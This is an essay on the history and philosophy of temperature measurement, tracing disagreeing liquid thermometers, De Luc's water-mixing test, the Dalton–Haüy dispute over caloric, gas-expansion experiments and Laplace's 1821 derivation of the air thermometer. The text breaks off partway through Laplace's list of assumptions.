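# Disagreeing thermometers and Regnault's criterion of comparability

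## Why thermometers calibrated alike gave different readings

In an ordinary thermometer, a liquid in a sealed glass tube expands as it warms, and the height of the column indicates the temperature. By the late eighteenth century, European makers built these instruments well, but their customers had found that thermometers containing different liquids agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, where the makers had marked them, and disagreed almost everywhere in between. To find out which one was right, a physicist seemed to need a thermometer already known to be right.

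Physicists worked for about a century on the problem of thermometers that disagreed. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, mixed hot and cold water to see which thermometer liquid gave the expected temperature. In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault asked only whether thermometers of one type agreed with one another, a requirement called comparability. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined a temperature that doesn't depend on any particular substance. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang recounts this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and most of what philosophers now write about it starts from his account.

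### Two marks and equal steps

The earliest instruments had no numbers. In the 1590s Galileo revived an ancient device, the thermoscope, which has a bulb of air at the top of a thin tube and a vessel of water at the bottom. Warming the bulb makes the air expand and push the water down the tube, and cooling it makes the water rise. As Machin (2024) explains in *Evolution of temperature measurement*, a thermoscope shows that something has become hotter but not by how much, and because the vessel is open, the water level also changes with atmospheric pressure. Ferdinando II de' Medici, Grand Duke of Tuscany, solved the pressure problem in 1654 by sealing alcohol in glass. Later makers increasingly used mercury.

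To put numbers on the tube, a maker needs fixed points. A fixed point is a state, such as melting ice, that everyone takes always to have the same temperature. The maker stands the thermometer in melting ice and scratches a line at the top of the column, does the same in boiling water, and divides the length between the two lines into equal parts: a hundred of them on the centigrade scale. This is two-point calibration. If *h* is the height of the column now, and *h*₀ and *h*₁₀₀ are its heights at the two marks, the reading is

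*t* = 100 × (*h* − *h*₀) / (*h*₁₀₀ − *h*₀).

A reading of 50 therefore means that the column has covered half the distance between the scratches. It does not yet mean anything else.

Makers had trouble establishing the two fixed points. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on Chang's book, lists twenty-two early choices of fixed point, including a candle flame, the greatest heat of summer, melting butter and the cellars of the Paris Observatory. Makers' thermometers still differed after they agreed to use water. In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee of seven, including De Luc and the chemist Henry Cavendish. *The Report of the Committee Appointed by the Royal Society*, by Heberden, Planta and colleagues, records that even the best makers placed the boiling point two or three degrees Fahrenheit apart. Water boils hotter under higher pressure, but nobody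 had settled the air pressure at which to mark the boiling point. Makers also differed in how much of the mercury they heated. The committee calculated that a thermometer with only its bulb in boiling water and its stem at 112 °F reads somewhat more than a degree and a half too low.

The committee advised hanging the thermometer in the steam of a covered pot, with the barometer at 29.8 inches. In steam, the vigour of the boiling changed the reading by a tenth of a degree at most. Readings still differed from day to day, usually by no more than a quarter of a degree, and the members wrote, "We do not at all know what this difference could be owing to."

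De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air, and at normal pressure the purged water reached 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively (Granados Mateo, *How scientists made temperature measurable*). So pure water does not reliably boil at 100 °C. The boiling point still works as a fixed point because nobody calibrates thermometers in water like that. Ordinary water holds plenty of air, ordinary vessels are a little rough or dirty, and steam stays close to 100 °C even when the water below it is somewhat hotter. With these precautions, makers could place both marks to within a fraction of a degree. Thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed by much more than that, and better fixed points did nothing to remove the disagreement.

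### Mercury, alcohol and water

Chang prints the readings of three thermometers calibrated at the same two points, and NYU's *Inventing Temperature* course notes on his second chapter reproduce them. Each row gives the three thermometers' readings in the same surroundings, in degrees centigrade.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
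| 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the middle row, the mercury column has made half of its full rise, the alcohol column 44% of its own, and the water column about a quarter. Nobody disputes these lengths, but the thermometers disagree when the lengths are read as degrees. The maker who divided the mercury scale into equal parts assumed that mercury expands by the same amount for every equal step of temperature, and the maker of the alcohol scale assumed the same of alcohol. If the surroundings have one temperature, these assumptions cannot both be true.

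The three readings are consistent with any one of the liquids expanding uniformly. If mercury expands uniformly, the surroundings are at 50°, and alcohol makes 44% of its expansion in the lower half of the scale and 56% in the upper half, so it expands faster as it warms. If alcohol expands uniformly, the surroundings are at 44°, and mercury makes half of its expansion in the first 44 degrees and half in the remaining 56, so it expands more slowly as it warms. If water expands uniformly, the surroundings are at 26°, and both mercury and alcohol expand faster below that temperature than above it.

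A thermometer also cannot show whether its own liquid expands uniformly. Mercury always appears to expand uniformly on a mercury scale, because the scale is defined by mercury's expansion. Comparing mercury with another liquid does not settle the question. In *The Problem of Coordination*, a preprint on the history of temperature, Rudnyi (2025) describes how mercury's rate of expansion varies with temperature when alcohol is the standard, and alcohol's varies when mercury is the standard.

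### Order and intervals

The three thermometers rank temperatures in the same order but give different values for the size of the differences between them. If one room is hotter than another, both the mercury and the alcohol stand higher in the hotter room. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the standard names for this distinction, calling a scale that gives only order "ordinal" and one that also gives meaningful differences "interval". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains both terms.

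A thermoscope gives an ordinal scale, which shows only the order of temperatures. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is also ordinal. It runs from 1 to 10, and a higher number means a harder mineral, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. The numbers on an ordinal scale can be replaced with any others that keep the same order, and no information is lost.

On an interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, equal steps stand for equal differences. Its values can be relabelled only by multiplying them all by a positive constant and adding a constant, as in °F = °C × 9/5 + 32. The zero is arbitrary, so ratios mean nothing, and a body at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. But the scale is meant to show whether the step from ice to a warm bath is as large as the step from the bath to boiling water.

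For the bath in the table where mercury reads 50, the steps from 0 to the bath and from the bath to 100 are equal on the mercury scale, but they are 44 and 56 on the alcohol scale and 26 and 74 on the water scale. These differences are not a matter of units, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit, because a linear conversion that takes 0 to 0 and 100 to 100 leaves every number unchanged and so cannot turn 50 into 44. The three thermometers share an ordinal scale, but each gives a different interval scale.

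A water thermometer does not always put temperatures in the right order. As Machin notes, water is densest at 4 °C, so a water column falls as it warms from freezing to that point, then rises. Near the bottom of the scale, the same height therefore corresponds to two different temperatures. A thermoscope can show this, since it needs only to register which of two states is hotter. This is a fair reason to reject water, but it does not help in choosing between mercury and alcohol, which put all temperatures in the same order.

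### The problem of nomic measurement

Chang calls the general difficulty the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws). It has four steps:

1. We want to measure a quantity X.
2. We cannot observe X directly, so we infer it from another quantity Y, which we can observe.
3. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y: X = *f*(Y).
4. We cannot find or test the form of *f* by experiment, because that would take values of both Y and X, and X is what we do not know how to measure.

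Here X is temperature, Y is the height of the column, and *f* is the rule the maker uses to divide the tube. The two fixed points set the value of *f* in only two places, by stipulation, and any number of curves pass through two points. Two-point calibration assumes a straight line, and the experimenter has no independent temperatures to check it against.

Adding more fixed points would not remove the disagreement. Suppose a maker adds the melting point of some pure wax, and that this point is perfectly steady. He can scratch a third line on every tube, but he can get the number for that line only from a thermometer, and a mercury thermometer would give a different number from an alcohol one.

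This circularity does not always matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a physicist who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether bodies expand when heated, which seems to assume the answer. The philosopher Allan Franklin and his colleagues replied in 1989 that she can check the mercury instrument against a gas thermometer, which does not depend on the law under test. This is a good reply for someone who already has grounds to trust a gas thermometer, but nobody did in De Luc's time, so it only moves the question from mercury to gas.

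Many philosophers, including Bas van Fraassen, call this circle the problem of coordination. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, states it a little more broadly, saying that we need a reliable way to measure a quantity to test a theory of it, and some theory of the quantity to test the way of measuring. Tal finds a similar problem outside physics, where researchers ask whether a questionnaire on quality of life measures what it should.

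### Four attitudes

What one makes of the table depends on what one takes temperature to be, and the NYU notes distinguish four attitudes.

An operationalist denies that the thermometers disagree. The physicist Percy Bridgman held in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". He considered length measured by ruler and length measured by timed light pulses to be, strictly, two quantities, "length-1" and "length-2". Likewise, the mercury thermometer measures mercury-temperature, the alcohol thermometer measures alcohol-temperature, and the readings of 50 and 44 are both correct. Bridgman allowed two quantities to share a name if their operations agree within experimental error, but these two thermometers agree only at the ends of the scale. A serious problem with this view is that a procedure that defines a quantity cannot be wrong about it, so it is hard to say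 what a better thermometer would improve. Bridgman later gave up the claim that operations are all there is to a concept's meaning.

Conventionalists want a single temperature scale and think that people have to choose it. In the simplest version of this view, any instrument will do if everyone adopts the same one. The best argument for this comes from the physicist Ernst Mach, who wrote in 1896 that there is no fact about which fluid expands more uniformly, because "equal intervals of temperature" has no definite application until someone picks a standard fluid. Mach thought that only the numbers assigned to thermal states were conventional. As Rudnyi points out, he treated it as a matter of experience that two bodies in thermal equilibrium share the same thermal state.

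More careful conventionalists give a reason for their choice. They adopt the thermometer that makes the laws of heat simplest. Henri Poincaré argued this way about time, tracing the rules for calling two durations equal to a preference for simple descriptions. On a water scale, nearly every other substance would expand in a peculiar way, which counts against water. But the test requires thermal laws to simplify, and eighteenth-century physicists had few. A scale that simplifies one law may also complicate another. Tal also objects that when physicists settled on air in the nineteenth century, they relied on detailed experiments about which instruments gave reproducible results, and a theory of convenient choices leaves out those experiments.

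Realists hold that temperature exists whether or not anyone measures it, so the surroundings in the middle row have one true temperature and at most one of the three readings is correct. This view makes the best sense of what instrument makers thought they were doing, because "error" then means distance from the true value. But it leaves realists with the whole nomic problem. They believe that *f* has a correct form but have no independent values of X with which to find it, whereas operationalists have no unknown X and conventionalists fix *f* by decision. De Luc was in the realist's position. He needed a state between the two fixed points whose true temperature he could work out beforehand, and he thought he could make one by mixing hot and cold water.

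## De Luc's test by mixing hot and cold water

In the simplest version of De Luc's test, an experimenter takes equal weights of water, one at the melting point of ice and the other at the boiling point, and stirs them together in an insulated vessel. The mixture ought to be at 50° centigrade, so a thermometer that reads 44° in it is wrong at that point. The experimenter can calculate the 50° without a thermometer, so the method seemed to offer a way out of the problem of nomic measurement.

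Unequal parts give the rest of the scale. One part of boiling water to three parts of ice-cold water ought to give 25°, and three parts to one ought to give 75°. Cavendish, who sat with De Luc on the Royal Society's committee, wrote down the general rule in a manuscript. According to *After chemistry and electricity, heat*, a study of his work, he put it at the foot of a page that he had largely crossed out, and it is the only equation its author found in his scientific papers. If *H* is the weight of the hot water and *h* its temperature, and *C* and *c* are the weight and temperature of the cold water, the mixture's temperature is

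*t* = (*H* × *h* + *C* × *c*) / (*H* + *C*).

The rule follows from setting the heat lost by the hot water equal to the heat gained by the cold water. The hot water cools by *h* − *t* degrees and the cold water warms by *t* − *c* degrees. If a pound of water gives up or takes in the same heat for every degree, then *H* × (*h* − *t*) = *C* × (*t* − *c*), and solving for *t* gives the formula.

### What De Luc found

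Granados Mateo counts De Luc among the major eighteenth-century authorities on thermometry. De Luc published his results in *Recherches sur les modifications de l'atmosphère* (Geneva, 1772). He used a scale with 80 degrees between melting ice and boiling water, so a mixture of equal parts of water at those two temperatures should be at 40 degrees. The NYU notes reproduce his comparison of seven thermometers at that temperature.

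| Thermometer | Reading at a calculated 40.0 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 38.6 | 1.4 |
| Olive oil | 37.8 | 2.2 |
| Camomile oil | 37.2 | 2.8 |
| Thyme oil | 37.0 | 3.0 |
| Saturated salt water | 34.9 | 5.1 |
| Spirit (alcohol) | 33.7 | 6.3 |
| Water | 19.2 | 20.8 |

All seven thermometers read too low, and mercury came closest. "Certainly nature gave us this mineral for making thermometers!" De Luc wrote. But mercury still read 1.4 degrees (about 3 °F) too low, only 0.8 of a degree closer than olive oil.

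De Luc also followed mercury along the whole scale in steps of five calculated degrees. These are some of his readings.

| Calculated | Mercury | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| 15 | 14.1 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 23.8 | 1.2 |
| 35 | 33.6 | 1.4 |
| 45 | 43.6 | 1.4 |
| 55 | 53.8 | 1.2 |
| 65 | 64.2 | 0.8 |
| 75 | 74.7 | 0.3 |

The shortfall is zero at 0 and 80, because De Luc marked the tube at those points, and it is largest near the middle. As the calculated temperature fell from 80 to 75, the mercury fell by 5.3 degrees on its own scale. The drop for each 5 degrees then shrank gradually, reaching 4.6 between 5 and 0. If the calculated temperatures are true, De Luc's figures imply that mercury expands about 15% more per degree near boiling than near freezing.

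De Luc could still reasonably prefer mercury. Its readings differed least from the calculated values, and the differences varied smoothly, so anyone who trusts the calculation can use the table to correct a mercury thermometer, for example by replacing a reading of 38.6 with 40.0.

Air is not among the seven. De Luc objected to an early air thermometer, four feet long, according to an old history of the instrument reproduced by From Old Books. A slight tilt let the air escape, and damp air expanded much more than dry air for the same heating.

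The figure for spirit is less secure than the one for mercury. Spirit boils well below the boiling point of water, and *Difficulties and Refinements* recounts that Martine, an earlier critic, had already used this against the spirit thermometers of the French naturalist Réaumur. In *New System of Chemical Philosophy* (1808), John Dalton pointed out that De Luc must have guessed at alcohol's expansion between 172 °F and 212 °F. De Luc's alcohol expanded by 35 parts in the lower half of the mercury scale and 45 in the upper half. Dalton could reproduce that ratio over a shorter range only with spirit that was three-quarters water, while his strongest alcohol expanded almost exactly in step with mercury between 50 °F and 170 °F. He concluded that De Luc's spirit had been weak. De Luc had tested its strength by whether it would fire gunpowder, which Dalton thought an indefinite test.

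### Two assumptions behind the calculated temperature

The calculated 40 is correct only if the mixture loses no heat. Some heat always escapes into the vessel and the air, which lowers the reading, and De Luc's readings were also below the calculated values. If a mixture has cooled from 40 to 38.6 before the reading, even a perfect thermometer reads 38.6. An experimenter can reduce this error by insulating the vessel and working fast, and can estimate the rest from how quickly the mixture continues to cool.

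The test also requires water's specific heat (the heat needed to raise a given weight by one degree) to be the same at all temperatures. Otherwise, the balance of heat does not give Cavendish's formula. If water needs more heat per degree when hot, the hot half releases more heat for each degree it cools than the cold half absorbs for each degree it warms, so the mixture ends up above the midpoint. If water needs more heat per degree when cold, the mixture ends up below it. Careful work does not remove this error, because it comes from the water and not from the apparatus.

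### Dalton's correction upwards

Dalton accepted De Luc's observation but rejected the calculation. In Dalton's Fahrenheit figures, the calculation gave 122° for a mixture of equal weights of water at 32° and 212°, while the mercury thermometer showed nearly 119°. Dalton held that the mixture was really hotter than 122°.

He reasoned from a theory of caloric, the material fluid that many physicists then identified with heat. In the version that the NYU notes trace to William Irvine, the amount of caloric in a body equals its heat capacity multiplied by its absolute temperature, measured from the point where the body holds no caloric. The body is like a bucket in which the water is the caloric, the width is the heat capacity and the water level is the temperature. If the amount of water stays the same, the level drops when the bucket widens and rises when it narrows.

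Dalton thought that a body's capacity for caloric increases as it expands. When hot and cold water mix, the mixture takes up about a ninetieth less room than the two did apart. He inferred that its capacity has shrunk and that the caloric it can no longer hold raises its temperature, much as air heats up when someone compresses it to charge an air-gun.

He gave two more reasons to think that water's capacity rises with temperature. The first was that capacity always increases when heating changes a body's form, from ice to water and from water to steam. The second was that Adair Crawford, the leading authority on specific heats, had found that dilute sulphuric acid and most other liquids he tried gained capacity as they warmed.

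None of this is conclusive. Dalton himself noted that ice gains capacity when it melts "even though its bulk is diminished", so a smaller volume does not always mean a smaller capacity. Crawford's result was for other liquids and relied on a thermometer.

Dalton's best guess was that water's capacities for heat at freezing, at the midpoint and at boiling are in the ratio 200 to 201 to 204. Even this 2% rise matters in Irvine's theory, which multiplies a body's capacity by its whole absolute temperature to find the heat it contains. In one illustration, Dalton put freezing water 2,520 Fahrenheit degrees above absolute cold. At that temperature, a body whose capacity grows by 2% absorbs as much caloric as would otherwise warm it by about 50 degrees.

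Dalton then replaced the scale with one that assumed water and mercury both expand as the square of the temperature, counted from their freezing points or points of greatest density. Mercury freezes at about −40 °F, so freezing water is 72 degrees above that point and boiling water is 252 degrees above it. The square roots of 72 and 252 are 8.485 and 15.874. Halfway between them is 12.180, whose square is 148.3. Subtracting 40 gives 108.3, and a correction for the uneven expansion of glass raises this to 110. On Dalton's scale, the true midpoint between freezing and boiling is where an ordinary mercury thermometer reads 110 °F instead of 122 °F, an error of 12 degrees. De Luc had found an error of three degrees.

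Dalton cited "four most remarkable analogies" in favour of the new scale. On this scale, pure liquids expand by the square law, the pressure of steam and the volume of air both grow by a constant ratio for each degree, and a cooling body loses its excess heat by a constant ratio in equal times. A careful conventionalist would also argue from the simplicity of these laws, but Dalton took it as a sign that his degrees stood for equal additions of caloric. That simplicity is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had built the square law into the scale at the start.

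### Haüy's correction downwards

Five years earlier, the French mineralogist René-Just Haüy had argued for a correction in the opposite direction in *Traité élémentaire de physique* (1803), a textbook for the French state secondary schools (lycées). He followed the chemical theory of caloric associated with Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier, in which free caloric raises the temperature, while combined caloric binds chemically to the particles of matter and does not affect a thermometer.

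According to the NYU notes, Haüy held that combined caloric makes a body expand and free caloric makes it hotter. At low temperatures the particles are close together and attract each other strongly, so pushing them apart takes more combined caloric. This leaves less of the entering heat to warm the body, so cold water needs more heat per degree than hot water. In De Luc's vessel, the hot water would give up less heat in cooling to the midpoint than the cold water needs to reach it, so the mixture would settle below 40.

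If the mixture was really at about 38.6, the mercury thermometer was correct, and the errors De Luc tabulated for it were errors in his own calculation.

Both critics started from the observation that water changes volume as it warms. In Dalton's theory expansion increases water's capacity for caloric, an effect that grows with temperature, while in Haüy's it uses up caloric, an effect that shrinks with temperature. They therefore drew opposite conclusions about the same vessel of water.

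### Why more mixing could not decide

If no heat was lost, De Luc's equal mixture shows that when the mercury thermometer reads 38.6, a pound of water has taken on half the heat it gains between melting ice and boiling. Mixtures in other proportions fix other points in the same way, and enough of them give the heat in the water for every thermometer reading.

The mixtures relate heat to the height of a column. To get temperature, the experimenter also has to know how much heat water needs per degree, and mixing can't establish that. Whatever temperature one assigns to the mixture, some variation in water's specific heat will make the heat balance. If the specific heat changes steadily from freezing to boiling, the balance for equal parts on the 80-degree scale is as follows.

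| Temperature assigned to the mixture | Heat per degree, from freezing to boiling | Mercury's reading of 38.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 44 (Dalton's scale) | Rises by about half | 5.4 too low |
| 40 (De Luc) | Stays the same | 1.4 too low |
| 38.6 | Falls by about 13% | Correct |
| 33.7 (the spirit reading) | Falls by about half | 4.9 too high |

Mixtures in other proportions would require a more complicated curve than a steady rise or fall, but some curve always fits. De Luc's row is the simplest, which is a reason to try it first, but it is not a measurement.

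According to Dalton, Crawford had seen part of this difficulty and knew that a thermometer could show the calculated mean in every mixture and still be wrong. If water needs more heat per degree as it warms, the mixture is hotter than the mean. If mercury also expands faster as it warms, the column stands lower than it should, and the two errors can cancel. Crawford still thought the mercury thermometer was out by no more than a degree or two, and Dalton admits that Crawford's authority had "overawed" him into keeping quiet about his own doubts.

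Dalton tried to avoid the mixtures by using ice. He melted two ounces of ice in the equivalent of 60 ounces of water, including the vessel, and noted how far the temperature fell.

| Water before, °F | Water after, °F | Heat that melted the ice, in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 212 | 200½ | 176½ |
| 130 | 122 | 150 |
| 50 | 45.3 | 128 |

In the first trial, 30 parts of water each lost 11½ degrees, or 345 in all. Warming the melted ice from 32° to 200½° took 168½ of those degrees, which leaves 176½ for the melting. Since melting the same amount of ice should always take the same heat, 128 degrees low on the mercury scale would represent as much heat as 176½ near the top.

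The result is sensitive to heat loss, however. If the vessel lost one degree to the air while the ice melted, the last column would rise by 31. Water near boiling loses heat quickly, so this alone could account for the gap between the first two rows. Even a perfect version of the experiment would have the same limit as the mixtures, because it compares the heat in water with degrees marked on a mercury tube. It can show that a mercury degree corresponds to less heat at the top of the scale, but not whether the mercury or the water is the cause.

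Using a different liquid would not help either, because its specific heat might also vary, and Dalton doubted that any two liquids would give the same mean. He thought water would absorb the same amount of heat for each degree only if its volume were held fixed, which would require "an extraordinary and perhaps incalculable force". He wrote that until physicists knew how water's heat capacity changed, it was "of little use to mix water of 32° and 212°" to find the true mean.

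To choose between Dalton and Haüy, physicists had to know how caloric behaves inside an expanding body. Gases looked like the easiest case because caloric theorists thought the attraction between gas particles was weak. In 1821, Pierre-Simon Laplace offered a derivation for gases.

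## The attempt to derive the right thermometer from the theory of heat

Dalton and Haüy disagreed about water because they had different accounts of what caloric does inside a liquid. But both thought that bodies expand because caloric pushes their particles apart against the attraction that holds them together. In a solid or a liquid, this attraction depends on the substance and on how far apart its particles already are, so the same amount of heat can produce different expansions in different substances and at different temperatures. Caloric theorists supposed that the particles of a gas are too far apart to attract one another noticeably, so caloric alone would determine how a gas expands.

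Dalton wrote in an 1802 paper that general laws of heat "are more likely to be derived from elastic fluids than from other substances", where "elastic fluids" means gases. In *Memoir on the Combination of Gaseous Substances with Each Other* (1809), the French chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac drew a parallel between heat and compression. The same pressure shrinks all gases equally but shrinks each solid or liquid by a different amount. He attributed these differences to cohesion, the force that holds particles together.

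### What Gay-Lussac and Dalton found in 1802

Dalton and Gay-Lussac independently found that all the gases they tried expand by the same fraction of their volume. William Whewell, in *History of Thermotics*, counted this law among the most important foundations of the subject. Many people call it Charles's law, because the French balloonist Jacques Charles had noticed the equal expansion of air and four other gases fifteen years earlier. Charles never published his results, and Gay-Lussac learned of them only by chance. Earlier published results disagreed widely. Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau and his colleague Duvernois had reported that some gases expand more than twelve times as much as others.

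Both men suspected damp apparatus. In *The Expansion of Gases by Heat* (1802), Gay-Lussac explained that a drop of water left in a flask turns to steam and fills about 1,800 times its former volume. The steam drives out much of the gas, and when it condenses, the experimenter wrongly attributes the loss to expansion.

A later volume of the same title, by Dalton, Gay-Lussac and colleagues (1902), gives both men's experiments in full. Gay-Lussac dried a flask, filled it with gas and heated it in boiling water, and some of the gas escaped through a tube dipping into mercury. He then shut the flask, cooled it and opened it under water. Water entered in place of the escaped gas, and he weighed it to work out how much the gas had expanded. A hundred measures of air at the temperature of melting ice expanded to 137.50 at the boiling point of water. Hydrogen expanded to 137.52, nitrogen to 137.49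 and oxygen to 137.48.

For gases that dissolve in water, he stood two matching graduated tubes over mercury in a heated vessel, one containing air and the other the gas he was testing, and watched whether the two gases reached the same divisions together. Ammonia at first expanded about twice as much as air. When the tube cooled, he found a trace of liquid and some needle-shaped crystals on the glass. He dried a fresh sample over caustic potash, and it then expanded as much as air up to 95°.

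Dalton trapped his gases in a narrow tube behind a plug of mercury. He found that 1,000 parts of air at 55 °F expanded to 1,325 at 212 °F, and that the expansion of four other gases differed from air's 325 parts by at most 8.

The figure of 37.5% was too high. *Gay-Lussac Did Better Than He Knew*, a conference abstract, gives the modern value as 36.6% and calls the error surprising, because Gay-Lussac's method could measure changes of volume to a few tenths of a percent. Gustav Magnus, who repeated the measurement in Berlin about forty years later, suggested that part of the error might have come from heating the flask in boiling water instead of steam. But a bath one degree too hot would raise the result by less than 0.4 of a percentage point, so this can explain only part of the error.

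Magnus also found that the gases do not expand quite equally. At constant volume, the pressure of air rose by 36.65% between the fixed points, that of hydrogen by 36.57%, that of carbon dioxide by 36.91% and that of sulphur dioxide by 38.56%. Laplace knew none of this in 1821 and could treat the law as exact.

### Equal expansion and uniform expansion

If all gases expand equally, gas thermometers agree with one another, unlike mercury and alcohol thermometers. But equal expansion does not show that equal increases in a gas's volume mark equal increases in temperature. Even if the volume of a gas at constant pressure depends only on its temperature, and in the same way for every gas, the function relating volume to temperature need not be linear, as Chang points out in a passage that NYU reproduces.

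The question was open enough that Dalton himself changed his answer. In 1802 he held that absolute temperature increases as the cube root of a gas's volume. By 1808 he had adopted a scale on which air expands by a constant ratio for each degree. Both rules are compatible with equal expansion. The table shows the temperature under each rule when a gas has completed half of its expansion between the fixed points, taking Gay-Lussac's 37.5% as the full expansion.

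| Rule linking volume and temperature | Temperature at half the expansion, °C |
|---|---|
| Volume grows by equal amounts per degree | 50.0 |
| Absolute temperature grows as the cube root of volume | 52.6 |
| Volume grows by a constant ratio per degree | 54.0 |

Gay-Lussac's pair of tubes could not distinguish these rules. Whichever is true, air and ammonia reach the same division at the same moment.

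In the same memoir, Gay-Lussac wrote that people generally took equal degrees to represent equal amounts of caloric, but that no definite fact supported this. He ended by saying that he still had to find the law of expansion "so as to establish the true progress of a thermometer".

Comparing gases with mercury did not reveal the law either. Dalton found that air expanded by 167 parts over the first 77½ degrees above 55 °F on a mercury thermometer, but by only 158 over the next 77½. Gay-Lussac later found that air and mercury expand in proportion between the fixed points. Even if Dalton had got the same result, it would have shown only that air and mercury follow the same law of expansion, not what that law is.

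### Dulong and Petit's comparisons above 100°

Thermometers that agree closely between the fixed points can still diverge above them, where they have no further fixed point in common. In 1815 the French physicists Pierre-Louis Dulong and Alexis-Thérèse Petit began to compare air, mercury and metals at temperatures up to about 300°. Jean-Baptiste Biot reported on their first results in *Extrait d'un Rapport fait par M. Biot, sur un Mémoire*, and Dulong and Petit published a longer study in 1818.

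For air, they used a dry glass tube that ended in a fine open point. They laid it horizontally in an oil bath beside a mercury thermometer, at the same depth, and stirred the oil to keep its temperature even. As the bath warmed, air escaped through the point. At the chosen temperature they sealed the point with a blowpipe and noted the atmospheric pressure. They then let the tube cool and broke the point under mercury, which rose into the tube because the air had contracted. By weighing the tube with this mercury in it, and again when it was full of mercury, they found the volumes of the hot and the cold air. In a second series they left the point open and dipped it in mercury while the tube cooled, and the results agreed with the first.

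Up to 100° they found no noticeable difference between the air and mercury thermometers. Above that, the mercury thermometer read increasingly high, and when it read 300° the air thermometer read 292°.

For metals, they laid two bars of different metals on top of each other and fixed them together at one end. They used a microscope and a finely divided scale to read how far the free ends moved apart. This measured the difference between the two expansions, which is easier to find accurately than either expansion alone. Biot gives the result for one high temperature in round numbers.

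| Thermometer | Reading in the same surroundings |
|---|---|
| Air | 300° |
| Mercury in glass | 310° |
| Metal | 320° |

Biot thought that nobody could have foreseen the result for metals. It does not mean that a metal's expansion speeds up more than mercury's, because a mercury thermometer shows only how much more the mercury expands than the glass. If the glass also expands faster when hot, the thermometer shows only part of the mercury's acceleration. Dulong and Petit tested this by heating mercury in an iron vessel and weighing what overflowed. Up to 100°, their result matched earlier measurements made in glass. At higher temperatures, far more mercury overflowed than would have if iron and glass had kept expanding in proportion.

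The size of the gap between air and mercury thermometers is uncertain. Wyatt Randall, who edited the volume by Dalton and colleagues, thinks Dulong and Petit used Gay-Lussac's 37.5% to turn air volumes into degrees. If so, correcting the figure would move their air reading from 292° to about 298° and remove most of the difference. However, Magnus used a better figure for air and still found nearly the same gap as Dulong and Petit. He concluded they must have used a better figure too, which Regnault thought extremely unlikely.

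Biot thought that a well-made thermometer could identify a temperature equally well with water, alcohol or mercury, provided that heat did not alter the liquid's constitution. To measure amounts of heat, however, physicists needed a substance that expands in proportion to the heat it receives, and he thought air the likeliest candidate. Other liquids expand increasingly fast as they approach their boiling points, so mercury probably does too, whereas air remains a gas over the whole range that experimenters could reach. After Dulong and Petit's results, Biot thought that perhaps only air could still be considered to expand uniformly, and he wanted someone to measure its expansion against quantities of heat.

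This is a reasonable argument by analogy, but the measurements do not establish its conclusion. As with mercury and alcohol, which substance seems to expand unevenly depends on which one is the standard. Air does have one advantage as the standard, because it gives every gas a simple law, while a metal would give one only to itself and any other metals that expand in proportion to it.

Dulong and Petit valued simple laws. In *Recherches sur quelques points importants de la Théorie de la Chaleur* (1819), they expected some properties of matter to follow "more regular and less complicated laws" if physicists could trace them to their underlying elements. But this was a hope about atoms, and it gives no reason to think that the simplest temperature scale is the true one. A conventionalist can choose a scale for its simplicity alone, but a realist also needs some reason to think that a gas's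 volume varies linearly with its temperature.

### Laplace's derivation

Pierre-Simon Laplace, the mathematician and astronomer, had advised Gay-Lussac on the experiments of 1802. In 1821 he tried to supply that reason, hoping to show that the air thermometer was the "true thermometer of nature", as Jonathan Freundlich recounts in *La mesure de la température*, a 2006–07 study that follows Chang.

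Laplace supposed that each molecule of a gas attracts and holds caloric. Some of this caloric is latent and exerts no repulsion. The rest is free, and although it also stays in the molecule, it repels the caloric in other molecules. Other caloric has left the molecules and travels through the space between them. Laplace called this the free caloric of space and defined temperature as its density.

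Let *ρ* be the density of the gas, which for any one gas is proportional to the number of molecules in a given volume, and let *c* be the free caloric in each molecule. Two molecules repel each other because their caloric does, so the force between them is proportional to *c* × *c*. The pressure is the push of one thin layer of gas on the next. Doubling the density doubles both the number of molecules that push and the number that they push against, so the pressure becomes four times as great. Therefore

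*P* = *K*₁*ρ*²*c*²,

where *K*₁ is a constant.

Molecules also continually emit caloric into the space around them and absorb it again. When the gas is in a steady state, each molecule absorbs as much as it emits. It absorbs in proportion to *T*, the density of the caloric in the space. What it emits is proportional to *ρc*, the density of the surrounding caloric that drives its own caloric out, and to *c*, the amount that it has to lose. Therefore

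*T* = *K*₂*ρc*².

Combining the equations gives *P* = (*K*₁/*K*₂)*ρT*. The density of a fixed quantity of gas is inversely proportional to its volume *V*, so

*PV* = *KT*.

Nobody could measure *c*, but it drops out. At constant pressure, the volume of a gas is proportional to its temperature, so an air thermometer divided into equal parts gives the true temperature.

The equation also contains Boyle's law, that pressure is inversely proportional to volume at a fixed temperature, and the equal expansion of gases. It gives a lowest temperature as well. If air at the boiling point fills 1.375 times its volume at the freezing point, then *T* is also 1.375 times as large, and melting ice lies about 267° above the point at which no caloric is left in the space. Dalton's illustration had put melting ice 1,400 centigrade degrees above absolute cold.

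To get this far, Laplace had to assume that:

- heat is a fluid whose particles repel one another;
- a molecule's latent caloric does not repel, while its free caloric does;
- gas molecules do not attract one another noticeably;
- the repulsion between layers adds up in the same way at every density, so that *K*₁ is constant, although nobody knew how the force between two particles of caloric changes with distance;
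- temperature is the density of the caloric in the space between molecules;
- a molecule's emission is proportional to *ρc* and to *c*, and its absorption to *T*.

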